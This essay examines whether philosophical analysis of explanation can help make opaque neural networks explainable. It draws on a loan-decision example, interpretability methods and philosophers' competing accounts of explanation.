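# Can philosophers help make machine learning models explainable, or only define what explainability should be?

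## Opaque models, explanations and the question in dispute

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make machine learning systems understandable to people. It responds to the black box problem. A neural network may classify photographs or diagnose diseases very well, yet even its engineers cannot always say why it gave a particular output for a particular input (Knoks and Raleigh, *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, 2022). Computer scientists develop the field's technical methods. Philosophers have joined them, largely because philosophers of science have long debated what explanation and understanding are.

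How much philosophers can contribute to making machine learning models explainable is disputed. One view is that they can clarify what an explanation is, which gives researchers a goal, but that this clarification can never produce a model that people can explain. Assessing that view requires a rough understanding of how these models are made and why they are hard to explain.

### A model that anyone can follow

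Take a lender who wants a program to decide on small loans. The model uses two facts about an applicant, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.06 × debt

The lender approves anyone who scores 1 or above. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 scores 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, so the lender refuses her.

She was refused because her income added only 1.6 to her score and her debt subtracted 1.2. She would have scored exactly 1 if her debt had been 10 or her income had been 55. The model is transparent because anyone who can do this arithmetic can work out the decision for the next applicant. They can also dispute the policy, perhaps because a thousand of debt counts 1.5 times as much as a thousand of income.

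The two multipliers are the model's weights. The lender could choose them by hand, but in machine learning a training procedure finds them from data. Suppose the lender has records of past loans, and the procedure starts with weights of 0.05 for income and −0.02 for debt. A past borrower with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 then scores 1.6, well above the line, although the records show he defaulted. The procedure shifts both weights slightly in the direction that lowers his score and moves on to the next record. It keeps adjusting the weights until the scores match the records about as closely as the formula allows.

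A neural network has the same ingredients, but many more of them. Its simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, are arranged in layers. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers as closely as possible. AlexNet, an older network that can tell dog breeds apart in photographs, has over 60 million weights, according to the magazine Nautilus. Current networks can have billions.

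Engineers do decide a lot before training. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) lists the number of layers, the number of units in each, the connections between units, the function that each unit applies, the learning algorithm and the loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce. The layout of components and connections is the network's architecture. The loan model's architecture is "multiply each of two inputs by a weight and add the results", whatever the weights are. A trained model is an architecture with its weights filled in.

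The difference matters because most of what people want to know about a network depends on the weights it learned in training. The same architecture, trained on different records, could approve the applicants whom the lender now refuses. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge from it.

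### What changes with millions of weights

If the lender replaces the loan formula with a large neural network, no one can say what a single weight means any more. This is a different problem from secrecy, because the lender still owns every weight and can print out the whole calculation behind a refusal.

One unit is enough to show why. Suppose a unit computes income − 2 × debt, both in thousands, and passes on the result if it is above zero and nothing otherwise. For an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 25, the result is −10, so the unit passes on nothing, and an extra 5 of income would not change that. If her debt were 15, the result would be 10, and every extra thousand of income would raise the unit's output. How much income counts therefore depends on debt. One such unit is easy to follow, but a network has thousands or millions of them, and most take their inputs from other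 units rather than from anything as recognisable as income. One can then no longer read off the weights how much her income counted.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, similarly say that scientists may know all of a network's parameters and still be unable to match the activity of its neurons to features that people recognise in the data. They also cite the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a computation epistemically opaque if it has too many relevant steps for a person to follow in reasonable time. Training a deep network and calculating a single output with it are both opaque in this sense.

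Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agrees that examining the training set and all the weights will not let anyone understand specific decisions. Part of his reason is that developers introduce randomness into the selection of data, the training and the evaluation. This seems the weaker part, because once training is over and the weights are fixed, a typical classifier always returns the same output for the same input, yet is no easier to understand. It is hard to understand mainly because of its size and entanglement.

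Simple kinds of model can also become opaque when they are large. Páez quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who pointed out that a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. If the lender's formula had 2,000 terms instead of two, it would still be a weighted sum, but hardly anyone could usefully explain why a given person was turned down. Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. Kästner and Crook define it as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter to someone's purposes, so the same network can be more opaque to a loan officer than to its developer.

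### Three approaches to explainability

Researchers have responded in three main ways, which differ in what they do to the network.

A post-hoc explanation method explains a finished model's outputs without changing the model. One well-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). Applied to the loan network, LIME would make many small variations on the refused applicant's file, record the network's output for each, and fit a simple weighted sum to those outputs. The weights show which facts mattered most for applicants similar to her. The weighted sum is a model of the network, which is a model of borrowers, and Knoks and Raleigh warn that writers on the subject use "model" for both.

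The obvious worry is whether an explanation is faithful to what the network actually does or merely sounds plausible. Knoks and Raleigh see no objection in principle to simplified models, since they are common in science. But an economist who simplifies a market knows what she has left out, while with a deep network there is no independent way of knowing what the simple version omits, so it is hard to tell when the omission will matter.

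Another approach is to build a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that people can follow the model itself. The loan formula is one example, and a small decision tree is another. The tree might check whether the applicant's debt is above 15 and, if it is, whether her income is above 50. Beisbart and Räz note that people can understand both how an algorithm builds such a tree and how the tree reaches its predictions, at least when the tree is small. Researchers have also tried to make large networks easier to follow by removing most of their connections, though *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that the networks lose some capability as a result.

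Mechanistic interpretability studies a trained network as it is to find the parts and causal steps that produce its behaviour. *Zoom In* (2020), an early statement of the approach, compared it to the arrival of the microscope in biology and claimed that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in the weights by studying the connections between neurons. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers discovered that CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if they stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the relevant part of the image would not explain why CLIP relied on the word instead of the object. Inside the network, researchers found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and allowed them to predict others like it.

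Kästner and Crook compare this kind of work to research in the life sciences, where people combine many experiments to work out how an organism functions. They concede that it may take considerably more time and labour than applying single methods to single cases.

### What philosophers do

None of the three approaches settles what would count as success, and much of the philosophical work starts with that question. Its most familiar tool is conceptual analysis, which means stating the conditions under which a concept applies and testing them on cases. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes moving back and forth between intuitive judgments about cases and an explicit account, where either may be revised to fit the other.

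Suppose someone proposes that any true account of the calculation behind a refusal explains it. This works well for the loan formula. For the network, it implies that a printout of several million multiplications explains the refusal to the refused applicant, which few people would accept. So the proposal must be amended to require that the account make her understand. But a friendly letter might cite a factor that made no difference to her score and still leave her feeling that she understands, so a further amendment has to rule that out.

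*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) gives a similar definition. An explanation of some aspect of a system, for a group of people, is something that makes any representative member of the group understand that aspect by working through it. Merely feeling that one understands is not enough. A system is explainable by a given means, with respect to that aspect and group, if that means can produce such an explanation. The means may be another program, a human expert or the system itself. Under this definition, a claim that a system is explainable must always specify the aspect, the group and the means.

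Bohlender and Köhl are computer scientists who borrowed vocabulary from the philosophy of science but did the conceptual analysis themselves. Philosophers are therefore not the only people who do such analysis, which makes it harder to say what research would have lacked without them.

When a concept is too muddled for analysis to recover anything useful, it can be better to revise it to serve a stated purpose, which philosophers call conceptual engineering. "Interpretability" is a candidate, since Lipton found that it covers several distinct ideas. Beisbart and Räz survey the proposed repairs. Maya Krishnan goes some way towards dropping the notion, arguing that researchers can pursue the goals behind it directly. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher distinguish explainability from interpretability. They hold that a network's output is already explainable, because one can give a causal account of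 it, and that interpretation is the further step of making that account easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz find this rather stipulative, since computer scientists who strive for explainability do not seem to think that they already have it. Beisbart and Räz therefore treat the two terms as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding. That usage is simpler, and the dispute over philosophy's contribution does not depend on distinguishing the terms.

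Philosophers also bring theories of explanation from the study of science, which differ over whether an explanation must be true and whether it must cite causes. They bring moral arguments too. People whom an algorithm turns down arguably have a moral right to know how it reached the decision, and the European Union's 2016 data protection regulation mentions a right to obtain an explanation. Beisbart and Räz suggest that such a right is mainly about justification. A rejected loan applicant wants the reasons that would justify the lender's decision, and she can have those without a full account of how the network works, though she still needs some explanation of its output. If Beisbart and Räz are right, the moral argument affects what researchers should build for her.

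### The value claim and the limit claim

The view that philosophers can define explainability but cannot help make models explainable combines two claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

The value claim is that philosophical analysis of explainability is useful to technical research. A common reason, given by Páez, is that methods for explaining a model or a decision have no well-defined goal without a grasp of what it means to understand one. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues criticize technical papers for crediting an algorithm with making a model interpretable and then assuming that interpretability will contribute to something else, such as trust. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) adds that engineers build their own assumptions about what explanations are into their methods, and that these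 assumptions affect whether the results are valid in a given domain. Philosophers have also offered goals. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers challenged researchers to build a system that would log an AI's beliefs, desires and similar states over time.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) give the most ambitious defence of the value claim in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, arguing that philosophers should be permanent partners in the field. They consider the objection that technical researchers can do the philosophy themselves, and reply that scientists can contribute, but that doing it well takes training and knowledge of the literature, and that collaboration reduces the risk of reinventing old ideas. This is a reasonable answer, but it supports a milder claim than the title's, namely that philosophers would help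 the field make progress sooner and with fewer mistakes.

The limit claim is that philosophical analysis cannot itself yield an explainable model or architecture. The claim is interesting if it means that the analysis leaves the hard part of the design open, so that someone with a perfect account of explanation would be hardly any closer to a network that satisfies it. Nobody would dispute the weaker reading, that a definition does not gather data or train a network. Bohlender and Köhl offer some support for the stronger reading. They observe that even where an explanation is possible in theory, designing the means to produce it may be an enormous practical challenge, and they regard software engineering as the natural field for research on systems explainable by design.

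Their definition also shows that the limit claim is ambiguous. If a system counts as explainable whenever some means can produce the right explanations, the lender could make the loan network explainable without changing its weights, by finding a procedure that reliably explains the network's refusals. A philosopher who supplied that procedure would have helped make an existing model explainable without designing a new one. Whether this refutes the limit claim depends on whether its defender means models in general or only new models and architectures.

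The view in dispute accepts both the value claim and the limit claim. One can also accept the value claim and reject the limit claim, by holding that a sufficiently exact analysis of explanation sometimes dictates how to build a model. A researcher who thinks philosophy is a distraction might reject the value claim and keep the limit claim. Rejecting both makes little sense, because analysis that could yield an explainable model would obviously be useful. Since the two claims are compatible, examples of helpful philosophy don't refute the limit claim, however many there are. Refuting it would require a model whose explainable structure came from the analysis.

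## The argument that analysis cannot produce an explainable model

Suppose the lender hires a philosopher, who works out exactly what an adequate explanation of a loan refusal would be. The lender still has the same network, and the engineers may have no better idea of how to build one whose refusals they could explain. The limit claim generalises from cases like this. As an argument, it runs:

1. Philosophical analysis states when a model counts as explainable.
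2. Stating the conditions of success does not supply the means of meeting them.
3. Making an explainable model consists in supplying those means.
4. Analysis is the philosopher's distinctive contribution.

So the philosopher's distinctive contribution does not include making explainable models.

This argument is a reconstruction, not a quotation from a defender, but its main distinction appears in the literature. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, says that research on interpretability includes conceptual problems, such as what it means in general to understand a phenomenon, and technical problems, such as formulating methods that provide understanding. Räz treats both as parts of one field, though, and does not make the further claim this argument needs, that progress on the conceptual problems does not advance the technical ones.

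### What analysis supplies

Philosophers aim to state when a model is explainable, but they have largely not done so yet. Räz notes that they have worked on scientific explanation since Carl Hempel's theory of 1948 and still have no account that everyone accepts. This does little to weaken the argument, because if philosophers cannot agree on the conditions for explainability, they are unlikely to be closer to providing a way to meet them.

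A better objection is that analysis does more than state conditions. *Why science needs philosophy* (Laplane, Mantovani and colleagues, 2019) lists four contributions philosophers make to science: clarifying concepts, criticising assumptions and methods, formulating new concepts and theories, and helping different sciences talk to each other and to the public.

Lucie Laplane and colleagues use the stem cell as their example of clarification. Laplane found that biologists were using "stemness" for four kinds of property. A cell may have it regardless of its surroundings, have it under the control of its surroundings, or acquire it from them, or the whole population of cells may maintain it. Attacking cancer stem cells makes sense if stemness is one of these kinds, and attacking the cells' surroundings makes sense if it is another, so each type of drug probably works better on some cancers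 than on others. Researchers could not have learned that from a definition of "cured". Laplane and colleagues report that the framework led researchers to investigate therapies that combine the two approaches with immune treatment, though other people still had to find drugs that worked.

Some of these authors are assessing their own work. Laplane did the stem cell analysis, and Thomas Pradeu, another author, helped develop the theory of immunity used as a further example. In *Biology Needs Philosophy, But What Philosophy?*, DiFrisco and Orzack (2026) are less optimistic. They think philosophy could improve reasoning in biology but mostly hasn't, because few biologists know what it offers, most philosophers know too little biology, and the norms of academic philosophy make much of the work irrelevant to biologists. But the argument is about what kind of help philosophers can give, not how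 often they give it, so a few good cases are enough to show that "analysis" should include distinctions and criticism as well as definitions.

Räz's own chapter draws such a distinction for machine learning, between what someone wants to explain and what the explanation may draw on. Loan applicants may have no interest in having a model's inner workings explained, as people sometimes claim, but an explanation of their refusal could still be better if it drew on the model's weights. An engineer who accepts this has a reason not to rule out methods that use the network's internals, though she cannot tell from the distinction which of them will work.

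### From a definition to a procedure

Sorting a list of numbers is a simple case in which a condition for success does not provide a method for meeting it. A list is sorted if no number in it is greater than the next one. Anyone can use this definition to write a checker that goes along the list and compares neighbours, but the definition does not provide a way to put a shuffled list in order. One fast method, which someone had to invent, is to split the list in half, sort each half in the same way, and then merge the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. For 20 numbers this takes at most 69 comparisons.

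But a checker can also sort a list if a program generates one ordering after another and runs the checker on each until one passes. Ten numbers have about 3.6 million orderings, which a computer can check in moments. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 77 years. A condition therefore supplies a means when it is combined with a search, but the means is practical only if the search is fast enough.

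Machine learning usually does have a good search method, because training lowers a network's error without trying every combination of weights. If someone could express explainability as a measure that training could optimize in the same way, training could reduce error and opacity together. A philosopher who provided that measure would contribute much more than a checker, because a method for finding models that meet the condition already exists. The second premise is therefore weaker for machine learning than for, say, bridges.

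### Conditions that a computer can use

Training cannot yet use most philosophical conditions for explainability, because a program has to be able to calculate whether a model meets the condition, and preferably how far it falls short. Bohlender and Köhl's definition is sensible but fails this requirement. It requires that a representative member of some group, such as loan applicants, come to understand the system, and no program can calculate a person's understanding from the model's weights. Researchers could ask people, but not after each of the millions of small adjustments that training may involve.

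Suppose instead that the philosopher proposes that the loan model should use few facts about each applicant. A program can count those. The lender could then choose whichever model has the lowest value of

errors + λ × number of facts used

where λ is the number of extra errors that the lender will accept in order to drop one fact. Say that one model uses 2,000 facts and misjudges 80 past borrowers, while another uses 10 facts and misjudges 90. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 100 and 90.1, and the small model wins. If λ is 0.001, they are 82 and 90.01, and the large one wins. The formula does not say what λ should be. That depends on how much the lender's errors matter compared with being able to explain them, which is partly a moral question.

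Counting facts works for choosing between finished models but is a poor guide during training. A slight change to a weight almost never changes the number of facts in use, so the count doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights. A common remedy is to replace the count with the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum falls a little whenever a weight shrinks, and lowering it tends to push many weights to zero. The remedy is a technical idea, though a small one, and the philosopher's proposal did not contain it.

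A condition can also be easy to compute and wrong. If explainability is measured by how well people can predict a model's outputs, a model that refuses every applicant gets a perfect score. Similarly, a program that throws a list away and returns the single number 1 satisfies the definition of a sorted list, which should have required the output to contain the original numbers. Finding such cases is a normal part of conceptual analysis. It becomes more important as the search gets more powerful, because training will produce a model that exploits such a flaw whenever that is the easiest way to get a good score.

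Sometimes analysis turns a vague request into a computable one. Räz begins with the open question of why a person received a certain output. He narrows it to why she received this output and not the other one, and then asks which inputs close to hers would have received the other. For the refused applicant, that means finding a very similar applicant whom the network would approve. A program can search for such an applicant if it has a way to measure how similar two applicants are. Other researchers had proposed such explanations years earlier, so Räz is describing this step rather than introducing it. Still, the step turns a question that no program could answer into one that a program can, solely by making it more precise. Other researchers have gone further and derived training objectives from a theory of causation.

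### What counts as making a model explainable

The third premise, that making an explainable model consists in supplying the means, omits the choice of what those means are for. According to *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023), any attempt to make models more explainable starts with the philosophical question of why anyone needs explainability and what information the tools should therefore provide. Engineers who skip this question may build a tool that works as designed but explains nothing that anyone wanted explained. For instance, they might give each refused applicant a ranking of the facts that most influenced the network, when the applicants want to know whether the refusal was justified.

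A defender of the limit claim can reply that choosing a goal is different from achieving it. A patient who decides to have a hip replaced sets the goal of the operation, but the surgeon performs it. This distinction seems right for hip replacements, where patient and surgeon already know what a working joint is. When working out the goal is itself difficult and unfinished, that work looks more like part of the design. The premise is reasonable as a claim about who did the engineering, but much less so as a claim about what the result depended on.

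Philosophers also sometimes recommend methods for explaining models. Kästner and Crook advise researchers to look for patterns in a network, divide its workings into functions, locate the parts that perform them and manipulate those parts experimentally. These are instructions for finding an explanation, whether or not anyone has defined one. On Bohlender and Köhl's definition, following these instructions could make an existing network explainable.

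It is doubtful how much of this approach came from philosophy. Kästner and Crook took the strategies from the life sciences, and they say that a small community of researchers was already working this way. They described the approach as a whole, defended the resources it requires and urged others to adopt it. Williams and colleagues suggest that philosophers' accounts of how scientists discover mechanisms could help interpretability researchers understand their own methods and "perhaps inspire new methods", and they are right to be tentative about the new methods.

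### Philosophers who do more than analyse

Kästner and Crook describe a division of labour that fits the fourth premise fairly well. Computer scientists develop the methods that generate explanations, philosophers characterise what society wants from AI systems, such as safety and fairness, and psychologists try to measure understanding. But this describes who has been doing what, and Kästner and Crook themselves depart from it when they recommend research strategies.

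One commenter on *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, an online list of open questions, calls philosophers best suited to provide conceptual analysis. The comment is about the concept of agency, and being best suited to conceptual analysis does not rule out other contributions. Laplane and colleagues hold that science and philosophy share the tools of logic, conceptual analysis and rigorous argument, and that philosophers can use them with a thoroughness and freedom that working scientists rarely have.

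Philosophers who run experiments are the hardest cases for the premise. Williams and colleagues name Ben Levinstein, Daniel Herrmann and Harvey Lederman, who have tried to replicate interpretability studies, and Jacqueline Harding, who has made philosophical criteria for representation testable. A defender of the limit claim may answer that philosophers are working as engineers when they run code.

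Sometimes that will be true. But if the defender always gives this answer, then any philosopher who helps build an explainable model becomes an engineer by doing so, and no case could count against the claim. The claim would then be only about how the defender uses the word "philosopher", not about what philosophy can do.

Pradeu, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *Philosophy in Science*, offer a test that avoids settling the matter by definition. They count a paper as philosophy in science if it applies philosophical tools to a problem that scientists could address with their own methods, and uses those tools to reach a scientific proposal. They doubt, for example, that all of the philosopher Patrick Suppes's scientific papers have much philosophical content. By this test, a philosopher who speeds up someone's training code would be working as an engineer. A philosopher whose account of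 belief determines which part of a network to alter, and what result to expect, would be doing both philosophy and science. The defender's answer is therefore right about some cases and wrong about others.

Pradeu and colleagues found 177 papers across the sciences that meet all three requirements, but the record is weaker in computing than in biology. Up to 2017, papers that philosophers of science published in computer science journals received about half the field's average number of citations, compared with 84% of the average in biology. Most current work on interpretability was published after 2017.

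In one of their examples, a philosopher came close to building something. Databases of biomedical knowledge use relations such as "is a" and "part of", which their makers had often left undefined or used inconsistently. In 2005 the philosopher Barry Smith and his co-authors proposed exact definitions, which became part of a working system when the makers of a database of chemical entities corrected their own usage in response.

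Cycorp, a company that has spent decades writing common-sense knowledge into a program by hand, has hired philosophers for similar work. One of them, Tim O'Keefe, describes his year there in a comment on *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), a list on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He says the company called its employees "ontological engineers" and mainly cared about the ability to represent statements and chains of reasoning in logic.

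In a hand-written program, people choose the contents and can read them afterwards, so a careful definition is already part of the system. A definition is not part of a neural network in this way, because training sets the weights and no one knows in advance where in the network a concept will end up. The gap between defining a concept and building it into a system is therefore much wider for neural networks. If analysis cannot produce an explainable model, the reason is how machine learning works, not that philosophy can never produce a working part of anything.

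### Whether the field needs philosophers

Williams and colleagues propose a partnership that would cover concepts, methods and ethical questions. They stress that philosophy can suggest new experiments and new interpretations of results, as well as expose mistakes.

One of their examples is sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a network's activity into simpler features. Depending on the settings, the same network may yield a few coarse features or many fine ones. Researchers often treat this as a defect because they assume the network has one correct breakdown, which a better tool would find. Philosophers of science have long held that mechanisms have several levels. A biologist may study an organ, a cell or the molecules in its membrane, and none of these is the only real mechanism. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a breakdown by how well it supports understanding,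 prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand, though they admit that some interpretability researchers already think this way. If this conclusion is right, some researchers can stop trying to fix the supposed defect, but they won't have a better tool as a result.

They accept that "armchair theorising achieves nothing" is a fair worry about philosophy that relies on reasoning from first principles, but reply that many philosophers now work closely with experimental results. They also add to their answer about training and background reading when responding to the charge that researchers can do the philosophy themselves. They argue that philosophers do not have to handle technical implementation, so they are often better placed to question how a field has framed its problems.

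These replies are in tension, because a philosopher who replicates experiments does a good deal of implementation, while one who avoids implementation relies more on armchair reasoning. A large enough group of philosophers could include both kinds, but we cannot simply add up the advantages of each and credit them to "philosophy".

Examples also support the do-it-yourself objection. Jang's *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* presents Lee Sharkey's analysis of mechanistic interpretability, which draws on Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences change, as a case study of the philosophical work that AI research needs. Because Sharkey is himself an interpretability researcher, his analysis does not show that the field needs philosophers, though it may well show that the field benefits from philosophy.

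When asked for proof that philosophy brings progress, Williams and colleagues point to influential interpretability papers that cite philosophers on causation and explanation, though they concede that such papers are exceptions. Citations are also weak evidence of progress. Pradeu and colleagues warn that many citations in science are perfunctory, so they also examined what the citing scientists said about the philosophical work. Williams and colleagues' better evidence is two exchanges, one about belief and one about introspection in language models, in which researchers changed their experiments in response to philosophers.

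AI companies evidently expect something from philosophers. Daily Nous lists four at Anthropic, including Carlsmith and Levinstein, and five at Google DeepMind. In July 2026 it added that Lederman was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". So at least two of the philosophers who have replicated interpretability experiments now have positions at an AI developer. Samuel Elgin, a consultant who also appears on the page, does quite different work. He gives AI systems moral dilemmas, challenges the weak points in their arguments and reports on how well they reasoned. He says the programming is completely beyond him. A doctoral student in AI ethics complains on the same page that most of the positions he sees require programming skills he lacks.

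The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, ran a fellowship for philosophers in 2023. It said the fellows would produce "new conceptual frameworks to guide technical research", which almost exactly matches the division of labour in the limit claim. It reported eighteen papers, on subjects including interpretability, and the fellowship's publications include Harding's work on representation.

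The lists show that the fourth premise is out of date as a description of the jobs philosophers do in AI organisations, which now range from conceptual work to evaluating outputs. But none of this shows that a philosopher has made a model easier to explain. An employer may hire philosophers for many reasons, and one reader of the Daily Nous list suspects that companies do it to make their products more acceptable to the public.

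### Three strengths of the limit claim

Whether the argument succeeds depends on how strong its conclusion is. The mildest version is that analysis alone is not enough to produce an explainable model. The sorting example supports this, and Williams and colleagues, who want philosophers and technical researchers to collaborate, have no reason to deny it. Almost nothing else that goes into a model, including the data and the architecture, is enough on its own either.

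The opposite extreme is the view that analysis contributes nothing to building. An old joke, sometimes attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman, says that philosophy of science is about as useful to scientists as ornithology is to birds. *Reflections*, an article on science education, interprets this to mean that scientists can make discoveries without philosophy, as birds can fly without ornithology. But birds already know how to fly. Researchers who want explainable networks are more like people trying to build a flying machine, who had good reason to study birds. If the view is about building in general, the biomedical databases are a direct counterexample. If it is only about neural networks, its defenders need to explain why a computable condition that came from philosophy could not enter the training objective, and the four premises do not explain this.

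An intermediate view is that analysis contributes only indirectly. Philosophers improve the goals, tests and criticisms that engineers work with, and the engineers do the building. This is the version worth arguing about, and the history of psychology offers a good parallel. In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett worked out the basic logic of an experiment to test whether someone can attribute to another person a belief that they themselves think is false. Psychologists first carried it out with children in 1983, and Laplane and colleagues call it a milestone. Dennett's idea allowed psychologists to detect this ability in children, but it did not give children the ability.

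In machine learning the line between detecting and producing is less firm, because engineers can train a network to do well on a test. If a philosopher's condition went into the training objective nearly as written, it would be odd to call the contribution indirect. If engineers first had to replace it with something a computer could handle, as they did with the number of facts in the loan model, they would deserve more of the credit. The more they had to change, the better the indirect version of the limit claim would fit.

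## What different accounts of explanation require, and for whom

The lender's engineers cannot make refusals explainable until someone specifies what an explanation of a refusal must contain. Philosophers have proposed many accounts of explanation, mostly with physics and biology in mind. Five are directly relevant to the loan network, and the lender would have to give a refused applicant quite different information depending on which one it followed.

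### Five accounts of explanation

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deriving it from a law. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the two conditions for such an explanation. The derivation must be a sound deductive argument, and at least one premise must be a law, or something like one, without which the argument would be invalid. For example, magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals, and someone has just brought a magnet close to a steel ball bearing, so the bearing moves.

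The derivation for the original loan formula is short. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 1, and the formula gives this applicant 0.4, so the lender refuses her. The derivation for the network uses a complete list of the weights instead of the formula and runs to millions of steps, but Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions set no limit on length.

Other philosophers, including Carl Craver, think that explaining something means describing the parts of the mechanism behind it, what each part does, and how they are organised to produce the result. Kästner and Crook apply this idea to trained networks, mainly using the example of an image classifier called InceptionV1. Chris Olah and his colleagues noticed that some of its neurons seemed to respond to curves. They traced the connections back through five early layers, involving about 50,000 weights, and found that simple edge detectors feed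 into line detectors, which combine into curve detectors. To check whether the neurons were instead recognising particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. One researcher then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using the same structure, and it responded to images much as the original did.

To explain the loan network in this way, engineers might look for a group of units that compares debt with income, check that disabling the group changes the decisions they expect it to change, and try to rebuild it. That would be a lot of work for one refusal, but the same findings would help explain thousands of others.

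On James Woodward's account, one thing causes another, roughly, if intervening to change the first would change the second or its probability, and an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, notes that Woodward also prefers stable causes, which keep their effect when background conditions change. Stability is a problem for networks, where extra income may affect a decision only once income is high enough relative to debt. Telling an applicant that income matters would mislead her unless she was also told over what range.

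The choice of which facts to change also matters. Engineers can lower the debt in her file and leave everything else alone, but she might have to pay off the debt with savings that the network also counts. She could then follow the lender's advice exactly and be refused again. Páez makes this complaint in *Axe the X in XAI* about many current methods, which treat the facts about a person as causally independent.

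The philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, the computer scientist) studied explanations of why one thing happened rather than another. On his account, a good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case where it did not happen. Suppose the refused applicant, with her income of 40 and debt of 20, has two neighbours with loans from the same lender. One has the same income but a debt of 10, and the other has the same debt but an income of 55. Under the original formula, both score 1. If she asks why the lender approved the first neighbour and not her, the answer is her debt, and if she asks about the second, it is her income. Both answers are correct, and neither requires the whole calculation. Engineers could start by comparing two applicants' files in the same way for the network, without knowing how it works internally. But real files differ in dozens of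 ways, so the engineers would have to change the facts one at a time, or in combination, to find which differences mattered.

The fifth account makes explanation relative to an audience and a purpose. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define a system as explainable, in a given conversation, to the extent that an explainer can give an audience the information it needs to draw certain inferences about the system. These are the inferences the audience needs for the purpose at issue in the conversation. For example, someone may say that he understands his fridge because he can keep food fresh in it, but say that he doesn't understand it when it breaks. He knows as much about the fridge as before, but his purpose has changed from using it to repairing it.

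Bohlender and Köhl also defined explainability relative to a group of people, but Nyrup and Robinson make it relative to a purpose as well, and they show that even a very simple rule can be useless to its audience. They imagine a system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images. Its only rule is that activity in a certain set of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule corresponds to nothing a traffic planner knows about roads. If they show the turn-off to a main road leading to the junction, she can see why the rule works and can anticipate that roadworks might make it unreliable. If they show a car park in another part of the city, she knows what the rule refers to but not why it works. A measure that only counted the facts a model uses would rate all three rules as equally explainable.

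### Can a network be too complex to explain?

Erasmus and colleagues argue that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the thing explained less explainable, which they call the indefeasibility thesis. They therefore reject the usual reason for calling neural networks unexplainable, which is their complexity. Suppose the refusal of an application follows from a law and some facts about the applicant. If we replace the law with a hundred more detailed laws that jointly entail it, the refusal still follows and is still explained. Similarly, a mechanism with a million extra parts is still a mechanism.

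They admit that it may make the explanation worse. For example, one can explain why some salt dissolved by saying that all salt dissolves in water and adding that a witch had hexed this salt. The hex is irrelevant, but the derivation is still valid. But saying that only hexed salt dissolves would explain nothing, because it is false.

Erasmus and colleagues' main example is an 18-layer network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms by density. When a hospital deployed it, its classifications matched the experts' in 90% of cases. They say that explaining one classification would mean listing every weight, the architecture and the numbers that make up the image, then deriving the output from them. Hardly anyone could follow this. They consider that a failure of understanding, which depends on the person as well as the explanation. They infer that accuracy trades off against how easily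 people can understand the explanation, not against explainability.

Páez replies that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because every output was produced by something. It is false if it means that someone can always give a true description of what produced the output. Erasmus and colleagues clearly intend the second meaning, since they say they are concerned with the explanations researchers actually give. The dispute is therefore about whether a true description is available.

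Páez's arguments against this vary in quality. He says that nobody can verify which weights the hidden layers use, because many different settings would predict equally well. He is right that the training data do not determine the weights, since swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. But the lender does not have to infer the weights from the data, because it can open the file that stores them. The argument works better for outsiders, such as the applicant, who cannot open that file.

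Páez also points out, fairly, that Hempel required laws to be general and excluded statements that merely summarise a finite number of particular facts. A list of one network's weights looks like such a summary. But earlier in the same chapter, Páez compares a trained model to a law of nature because it covers infinitely many possible inputs. A statement of what the network would do with any applicant's file has that kind of generality. I think whether to call such a statement a law matters mostly to Hempel scholars, since the derivation is accurate either way.

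Páez argues against the mechanistic accounts that talk of causes in a network is only an analogy, since the network is a mathematical function. This seems wrong for a network running on a computer. Engineers can change a stored weight and see the output change, which on Woodward's account is enough to make the weight a cause. Páez thinks an account like Woodward's suits machine learning better than the ones Erasmus and colleagues chose.

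I think Erasmus and colleagues are right that a large network's outputs have true explanations, at least for someone with access to the weights. The point is limited, though, because people who asked for explainable AI did not want a derivation with millions of steps. Páez would drop the word "explanation" here and aim for understanding, which he defines by successful use. People understand a system to the extent that they can do things like predict its outputs, fix it, or even game it.

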